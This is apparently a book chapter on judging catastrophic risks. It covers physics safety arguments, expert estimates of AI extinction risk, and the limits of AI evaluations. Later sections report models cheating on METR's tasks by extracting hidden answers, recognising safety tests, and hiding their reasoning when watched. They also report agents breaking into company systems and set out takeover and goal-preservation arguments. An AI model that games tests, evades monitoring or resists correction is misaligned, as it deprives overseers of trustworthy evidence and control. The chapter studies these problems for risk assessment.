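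Observer selection undermined one official risk assessment. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might produce a form of matter able to convert the whole earth into more of itself, or set off a collapse of empty space. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and that the earth, the moon and the stars are still here. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recount in *Probing the Improbable* that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in this argument in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Even if such disasters were common, any surviving observers would live on a planet that had escaped them and would see much the same sky. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by considering when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most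 observers would live on planets that formed early, but the earth formed fairly late, which suggests that they are rare.

Philosophers disagree about how much observer selection weakens survival as evidence of safety. In the example, a planet picked at random is eight times as likely to have historians if the transitions were safe, and some philosophers argue that the historians should therefore count their own existence as evidence of safety. Observer selection is also less of a problem for smaller disasters. Wars, epidemics and reactor accidents leave plenty of witnesses, so their frequency is a much better guide than the absence of extinction.

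### Calculating before the first attempt

When a danger has no precedent, scientists can try to calculate it from theory, as the physicists at Los Alamos did before the Trinity test. A bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. A report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared these two rates. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-sustaining reaction was likely at any temperature, because the losses to radiation always exceeded the gains. The three chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and even in the worst case the losses were about 1.6 times the gains.

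"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" ended by calling for further work, but it dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, so nobody at Trinity can have ignored that advice. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein says it is unclear whether the physicists used the same reasoning before the test, though it was probably similar. In October 1945, Edward Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller was overstating the old doubts to make his new certainty more convincing.

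The physicists turned out to be right by a wide margin, but this was known only decades later. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated what it would take to set off such a reaction in the oceans. The water would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. The 1946 report had left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. That same year the physicist Percy Bridgman, who worried about an underwater test, warned that even the best mind lacks the imagination to foresee what may happen far into new territory.

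The calculation of whether the atmosphere could ignite compared energy gained with energy lost, which doesn't produce odds. If the calculation was right, the atmosphere could not ignite, so nearly all the risk lay in the chance that it was wrong. People sometimes put the odds of ignition at three in a million, but on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that figure appears only in a reader's comment, which attributes it to a book by Daniel Ellsberg.

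Less than nine years after Trinity, scientists at the same laboratory did get a calculation badly wrong. They expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 when it exploded on 1 March 1954. They had assumed that one ingredient, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, but Ord and colleagues explain that it supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and irradiated a Japanese fishing boat so heavily that one of the crew died. The designers understood the basic physics and knew the stakes were high, but their model was too narrow.

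In *The Precipice*, Ord compares this failure with the ignition calculation, which was correct. One right answer out of two is a poor record for a method when everyone's survival depends on it, though it does not mean that Trinity carried a 50 percent risk.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turn this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. A scientist who calculates a risk gives us P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument contains no serious mistake. What we need is the chance of catastrophe whether or not it does:

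P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and we suppose that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. With the same two assumptions about flaws, other calculated risks change as follows:

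| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a thousand |

Once the calculated risk is far below one in a million, lowering the figure further achieves nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who said in a talk that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had a chance below 10^(−40) of creating a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to justify acting on a number that small.

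The rate at which journals retract papers gives some indication of how often arguments are flawed. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but in a statistical model that assumed every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, it was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Many mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

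Ord and colleagues also suggest checking the theory, the model and the calculation separately for mistakes. Lord Kelvin estimated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. At Castle Bravo the theory was sound, but the model left something out. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Small chances of error also add up. One safety analysis for the New York collider had about 30 steps and put the risk below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one.

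The danger that remains if the argument fails, P(X | not A), is the hardest part to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. Lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million in the worked example reduces the overall risk to about two in a billion. Many flaws in safety arguments are harmless. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the cosmic ray argument, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the analysis for the collider had given. The formula therefore can't show that an experiment is dangerous, but it does show that a safety case must include a reason to expect little harm even if its main argument is wrong.

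Ord and colleagues applied this to the Large Hadron Collider. If, purely for illustration, society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the chance of destroying the earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million, since 6.5 billion people were alive at the time. If the safety argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of destruction given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no basis for confidence that it was, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as conclusive.

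A second argument reduces the problem if it could still hold when the first fails. The physicists who assessed the collider offered three arguments. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that the earth would have stopped, yet the earth has survived. If that reasoning failed too, any black holes that could quickly consume the earth should already have destroyed dense stars that still exist. All three arguments would have to fail before the collider could be dangerous, though three arguments that share an assumption offer much less protection.

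Allowing for mistakes in a calculation raises the estimate of a very small risk. A mistake could have made the estimate too high or too low, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it could be too low by far more. For the same reason, someone who is 99.9 percent sure of catastrophe should be less sure after allowing for mistakes. The adjustment hardly matters in the middle of the range. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk that changes from 10 percent to 10.001 percent.

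### What experts believe about AI

Nobody has a calculation like this for advanced AI, so people rely on expert judgment instead, and some recent estimates are very high. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He says the number is not meant to be precise. He uses it to convey that several basic disagreements about AI remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

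Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said in lectures in November 2026, which 80,000 Hours republished, that the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on earth, and people would be unable to stop them. He thinks many people might well die, but a takeover need not mean extinction. He hopes the real risk is much lower because developers will not go as fast as they can, but he still considers it exceptionally high.

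To turn Christiano's estimate into an overall risk, we also have to predict what developers will do. Suppose there is an even chance that they go as fast as they can, and that greater care would cut the risk of takeover from 50 to 10 percent. The overall risk would then be 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30 percent. These two assumptions are invented, but they show why people who agree about the technology can still give different estimates of the overall risk. Much could also depend on policy, since under them moving from the fast route to the careful one would remove 40 percentage points of risk.

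Other researchers have given estimates between these figures and 10 percent. *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three. *AI safety warnings finally heard* (Shapshak, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting it above 10 percent within a decade. *That's Terrifying* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) gives Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods, so averaging them would make no sense. They also come from people who chose to speak about the danger and whose warnings made the news.

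Surveys avoid some of this selection. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent. The median rose to 10 percent when they asked specifically about people failing to control AI, even though this is only one way of reaching the same outcome and so can't be more likely. This suggests that many respondents had no settled figure in mind.

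The lowest estimates come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Karger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting shorter-term events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, less than a hundredth of Irving's figure. The two groups had months to exchange arguments, but their views barely converged.

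The superforecasters' record with ordinary events gives their estimate some weight, but they did badly on AI. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened. The AI experts gave it 8.6 percent, which was also too low. This is a reason to distrust the forecasts of how fast AI would progress, but it doesn't show that the forecasts of extinction were too low, because a person can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that people will keep control of it.

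### What the numbers are good for

Freedom Bunker reports that Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed a 10 percent figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science". Christiano concedes that there is no quantitative model and no set of similar cases to consult, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. But the same is true of an estimate of 0.38 percent, and of the belief that the risk is too small to bother with. People who reject all estimates still have to decide whether to go ahead, and going ahead makes sense only if they think the danger is acceptably small.

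*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is also a choice. The usual objection that a large enough imagined disaster could justify banning anything applies to tiny probabilities, and the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are not tiny.

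A rough estimate of a risk can be enough for a decision if we know how much risk we would accept. In Jones's example, where extra consumption loses value fairly quickly, people accept a total extinction risk of up to about 4 percent. Anyone who adopts that threshold would reject a risk of either 10 percent or 50 percent but accept one of 0.38 percent. Research that helps them tell whether the risk is nearer 10 percent or 0.38 percent is therefore more useful than research that helps them tell 10 percent from 50 percent.

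Cremer and Kemp think putting numbers on existential risks does harm. In his book, Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, with AI the largest contributor. They object that his figure for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, which may be a poor way to find out whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Nobody can check how accurate the estimate is, yet a number sounds scientific to most readers. Journalists have also repeatedly reported the one in six as a chance of extinction, although Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

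They also argue that risk estimates can hide value judgments. Whether a future without much technological progress counts as a catastrophe depends on what someone wants from the future, so two people who agree about what will happen may disagree about the risk. Speculative dangers can also get too much attention, because they are easy to build a complete story around and hard to rule out. They would rather researchers asked how much a given process raises the overall chance of extinction, including through its effects on war, food supplies and other weaknesses. Because one group may accept a risk that another would refuse, they want the public to have a say in which risks are worth taking.

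This criticism is strongest against a single figure for a loosely defined outcome, especially when someone multiplies that figure by the value of trillions of future lives. It is weaker against a range, with reasons given, for a clearly defined event such as extinction. Cremer and Kemp themselves propose a plausibility threshold to keep attention away from highly improbable events, and applying it also requires a rough judgment of probability. But they are right that AI experts have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept.

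The estimates above of the risk of extinction from AI range from less than 1 percent to about 50 percent. These are opinions, and the true risk may lie outside this range. A government that plans around the low end will keep more of the benefits of fast development but will be underprepared if the danger is real, while one that plans around the high end may give up years of medical and economic progress to prevent a disaster that would never have happened. Anyone who wants to act on a narrower range should say which arguments for the other estimates they reject.

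Forecasters can test an estimate of extinction risk by checking what the same reasoning predicts about smaller events, since nobody would survive an extinction to correct the estimate. Ord and colleagues recommend this where an estimate also implies how often lesser disasters should happen. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano believes the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize full control. Optimists and pessimists could both say now how many such incidents they expect in the next year and how serious the worst will be. If incidents keep exceeding the optimists' predictions, the optimists should raise their estimates of the risk. If serious incidents become rare while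 AI systems grow more capable and more widely used, the pessimists should lower theirs.

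## Measuring how a transition is going while it is under way

Counting incidents helps people judge a transition only if the count is accurate and arrives while they can still act on it. Anyone managing a transition has to decide which indicators to watch and what readings would make them slow down or change course. Reacting to every bad reading would sacrifice benefits needlessly, but an unmistakable one may come too late. An indicator can mislead them if it lags behind events, if someone is optimising it, if it leaves out the changes that matter, or if measuring something changes how it behaves.

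### Results that arrive after the decision

Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears several decades after exposure. British asbestos imports were highest in the 1960s and early 1970s, but deaths from the disease levelled off only in the 2010s, at about 2,500 a year, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Death figures from the years of peak imports therefore reflected the much lower exposure of earlier decades. Wage figures for the industrial revolution took even longer to appear, and by then everyone they covered had died.

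Delay does more harm when the quantity being measured is growing fast. If it doubles every d months and the latest figure is L months old, the true value is 2^(L/d) times that figure. A six-month-old figure is only about 3 percent too low if the quantity doubles every ten years, but if it doubles every four months, the true value is 2.8 times the figure.

The AI company Anthropic has had this problem with its own research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic described this threshold to investors before its shares went on sale. In October 2026 the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the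 threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

Expectations are worth counting because test scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind them is finished. But outsiders often have to take forecasts on trust, since they can't check them as they can check a measurement. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

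If revisions to an indicator keep going in the same direction, the indicator may be lagging. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz follows the published estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. The estimates rose from at least 1.5 times to about 1.7 and then 1.9 times within roughly six weeks. Two upward revisions could be chance, and some of the increase may reflect real acceleration. But if the next few revisions are also upward, the current figure is probably too low.

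### Scores that become targets

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tended to break down once the authorities used them to control the economy. His observation, now called Goodhart's law, applies to any measure used as a proxy for an unmeasured outcome.

Suppose an hour of honest work adds one point to both the outcome and the score, while an hour of gaming the score adds three points to it and nothing to the outcome. As long as nobody cares about the score, people do honest work, and ten hours of it produce ten points of each, so the score matches the outcome. Once pay depends on the score, people spend those ten hours gaming it instead. The score rises to 30 and the outcome falls to zero, but anyone watching only the score would think that results had tripled.

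Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) argues, under the heading "You get what you measure", that AI could widen the gap between what people measure and what they want. Trial and error can train a machine to pursue any goal that people can score, so he expected AI to become much better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and much better at persuading people than at helping them find out what is true. He thought this failure would be gradual rather than sudden. Measured results would keep improving while drifting away from what people wanted, and people would gradually lose the ability to correct the problem.

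According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano argued in his lectures of November 2026 that training now produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes makes it cleverer instead of stopping it. Goodhart's law predicts this, because trainers can penalise only the cheating they detect.

Cheating has already ruined one important measurement. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50 percent time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used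 its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

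METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

How to score a model's cheating depends on what the measurement is for. An employer deciding how much work to hand over to the model should count cheating as failure. Someone assessing whether the model could break out of a secure system has reason to count at least some cheating as success, because finding and exploiting bugs is the ability being measured.

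The measurement would have been imprecise even without the cheating. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. When a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, the test can show that it is better than its predecessors but not by how much. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the earlier example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate of about 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration that spring was real or a statistical artefact.

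### Changes that the statistics leave out

National statistics count sales, wages and machines fairly well, but they leave out most of the reorganisation that a new technology requires. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how this distorts measures of productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and capital. To benefit from computers or AI, firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work. This takes paid hours, but most of the result is not counted as output. Measured productivity therefore grows too slowly at first, then too fast once the uncounted investment starts to raise output.

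A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For one year, ten of them redesign the production process. Output drops to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the firm has gained a better process. The next year, all 100 work in production again and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, although the new process is 10 percent more productive than the original.

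Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted the official US figures for hidden investment connected with computers and software, and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. Flat productivity in the early years of AI is therefore weak evidence that little is changing. But an enthusiast could explain away any disappointing figure by citing the J-curve, the pattern in which hidden investment holds down measured productivity before a later surge. We can test that explanation by checking whether firms are making the hidden investment, such as retraining people or redesigning jobs. If they aren't, there is no reason to expect the surge.

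Lee notes that most tests of AI models use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, people often have to find out what the task is, deal with others who want different things, and accept that people will disagree afterwards about whether they did it well. A model's scores could rise for years without showing whether it can handle such work.

Public data may also omit the strongest models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observed that the acceleration at Anthropic is visible only in data that include its unreleased models. Someone looking only at the released models could reasonably have concluded that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

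### Subjects that recognise the test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

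Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that some of its models behaved differently when they appeared to recognise an evaluation. OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, recognised safety tests about half the time, according to 80,000 Hours. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, which weakened the other main way of checking a model. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

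Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes a test, while an unsafe one passes every test it recognises and 20 percent of those it doesn't. If unsafe models never recognise tests, a single pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 83 percent. If they recognise half the tests, a pass raises it to 62.5 percent, and if they recognise all of them, it stays at 50 percent.

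Running more tests may not catch an unsafe model that behaves well when it recognises a test, because recognition probably depends on the kind of test. The situations that matter most are those in which a model could easily escape or seize control, and these hardly ever come up in ordinary use, so they look like tests. More tests would solve the problem if recognition were random. A model that had a 50 percent chance of recognising each test, and passed only the ones it recognised, would pass ten in a row about 0.1 percent of the time.

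OpenAI has tested new models under realistic conditions by sampling real conversations that users had with an existing model and having the new model respond instead. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI used this method on coding tasks from its own employees. In about one task in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. The method is good at finding everyday faults but much less useful for rare disasters, because ordinary conversations contain few opportunities to cause one.

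Test results that show few faults have also become hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by the misconduct it found in GPT-5.6 Sol, because the misconduct was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. This suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR could become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. It added that a conventional test before release cannot determine whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

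### How fast AI speeds up its own development

If AI is speeding up AI research, people will have less time to respond to every other warning sign. AI companies hold most of the relevant data, and they measure themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic does not reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to inflate the number.

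Employees' own impressions are more dramatic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole gets done only about twice as fast.

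METR (2026) had made similar objections in May 2026, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and badly framed. In its August report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

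METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen staff and studying internal test scores, computing use and data on unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

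The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is good evidence of some acceleration, but the interval includes two, so the index alone can't show whether the pace has doubled. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

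METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It was much less sure of its guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as more data came in. The acceleration could look larger than it is because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has at times understated growth in practical effects.

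The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a different kind of measurement, with less striking results. The experiment compared what people and AI models spend to achieve the same improvement in training a small language model. After careful checking, the apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of only about 1 and 1.5 percent. This is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because the models in this experiment were weaker and worked alone, whereas Anthropic staff told METR that the speed-up there came mainly from AI assisting people.

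Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the danger.

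This is a serious reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker one to keep it from a government inspector bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report. For now, readers have to rely on METR's judgment. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. After the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, and that the public should not treat such work as robust formal oversight.

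The report still changed minds. Mowshowitz reports that the forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz complained that people should have revised their views months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same trend. But the companies had products to sell, and an outside investigation gave people a better reason to believe them.

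### Deciding before the evidence is complete

In 2025, the first International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Measures they take early, on limited evidence, may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared for the harm or it may be too late to prevent it.

How much evidence decision-makers need before taking a precaution depends on how harmful it would be to take it unnecessarily and how harmful it would be to omit it when it was needed. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking if the chance that it is needed exceeds C/L. If the loss would be fifty times the cost, the threshold is 2 percent, which is far short of proof. A costly precaution against a modest harm needs much stronger evidence. Waiting for more evidence makes sense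 only if it is likely to arrive before the harm.

Policymakers can ease the dilemma by deciding in advance which outcome to measure, how to measure it, and what evidence will trigger which action. Without METR's standard method for scoring cheating, anyone could have picked whichever of its three results suited them. Anthropic's threshold is fairly specific. It requires a year's progress to equal two years at the earlier pace, with automation plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. But the company may also declare the threshold met based on its own forecasts.

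A threshold also has to allow for error in the estimate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 around a central estimate of two means that the true acceleration could be one and a half times the estimate. Someone who wants to act before the true figure reaches two should act when the estimate reaches about 1.3, and earlier still if the data are months old. This will cause some false alarms, so the first response should impose little burden, such as closer monitoring, and more burdensome measures should follow at higher estimates.

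A threshold is of little use if meeting it doesn't require any action. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to reach a state of "eyes on everything", in which it keeps records of all critical development work and AI systems watch for security threats and misconduct. It also plans stronger security and more systematic tests of its models' goals. But when it announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following on its own.

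Companies should not be the only judges of their own measurements. 80,000 Hours points out that each company currently sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds when it likes. METR (2025) set out to assess whole companies at regular intervals. This suits the problem better than testing one model before its release, because much of the danger may come from models that a company uses only internally. Several companies, including Anthropic, have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. This will be most useful if the evaluators can publish unfavorable conclusions without the company's permission.

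Finally, people need a record of what nobody is measuring. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A fuller record for AI would include work that is hard to grade, other companies' internal models, and behaviour in situations too dangerous to stage. Without such a list, people can easily assume there is no danger because no measurement has shown any.

### Whether imperfect indicators are good enough

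People can still act in time when measurements are poor. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments still agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut the chemicals they suspected of damaging the ozone layer, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic thinning.

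The ozone layer was easier to measure than AI, though. Once scientists took the readings seriously, they were measuring the outcome itself rather than a proxy. The ozone layer also could not recognise that it was being measured or learn to produce better readings, and it thinned over years rather than months.

AI companies have also acted on imperfect indicators. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding how good Astra was at hacking, and Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model for a similar reason, which may have cost it revenue. Both companies were responding to evidence of a capability, which even a badly designed test can provide if the model finds unknown flaws in widely used software. It is much harder to show that a model will not misuse such an ability, and Astra was released without that evidence.

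The threshold for automated research is a harder case for the reply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. If it had, the announcement on 10 November came almost four months late, and at double speed Anthropic would have made progress in that time that used to take nearly eight months. The delay apparently did no great harm, but it would matter much more if the models were dangerous when they crossed the threshold.

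## Choosing among approaches that cannot be tested in advance

Measurements can show that a dangerous capability is close without showing which safety method will keep it under control. Somebody still has to divide money, computers and researchers among the available methods. This is unusually hard for the most dangerous systems, because the first real test of a method may come when its failure would be fatal.

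### One attempt that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), base much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on this difficulty. Developers find their methods by trial and error on AI systems too weak to overpower people. When they build a system strong enough to do so, the methods have to work on it too. If the methods fail then, there may be nobody left to correct them.

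An approach's success with the weaker systems is poor evidence that it will work with the strong one, because only the strong one could act without being caught. Similarly, if an auditor checks every payment a new treasurer makes, years of honest accounts show that the treasurer is honest under supervision, but they say little about what he will do once he can empty the account unseen.

MIRI's *The Problem* explains why people could not just try again. An AI that pursues a goal has reason to resist anyone who tries to change that goal, since the change would make it less likely to reach the original one. Many of the relevant faults may also not appear in weaker systems. MIRI compares this with the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people had the technology to make junk food.

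The argument holds even if AI improves smoothly, because some system will still be the first that could take over. MIRI also thinks a sudden leap in ability is likely, and points out that Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

This shows that one attempt will matter more than all the others, but it doesn't show that the attempt will fail. Apollo 11 landed on the moon at the first attempt, two months after Apollo 10 had rehearsed almost every step and flown to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. AI developers are in a worse position than the Apollo engineers, who understood the forces on a lunar lander, because nobody can yet read an AI system's goals from its internal workings.

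### Early warnings and slow adoption

Paul Christiano has long argued that people can learn a good deal before the critical attempt. In "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), he expected AI to transform the economy gradually enough that world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. People would then have time to study systems that were almost able to take over. In a 2022 essay on his disagreements with Yudkowsky, he accepted that alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has to work on the first critical try, but he argued that earlier experiments and failures can still teach something useful.

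By November 2026 he thought that many of the warnings had arrived. According to 80,000 Hours, he said in his lectures that recent events were roughly what one might expect shortly before something really bad. He called the available fixes promising but partial, and saw a high risk of takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. His reply to Yudkowsky therefore depends on people turning the warnings into working fixes before much stronger systems arrive.

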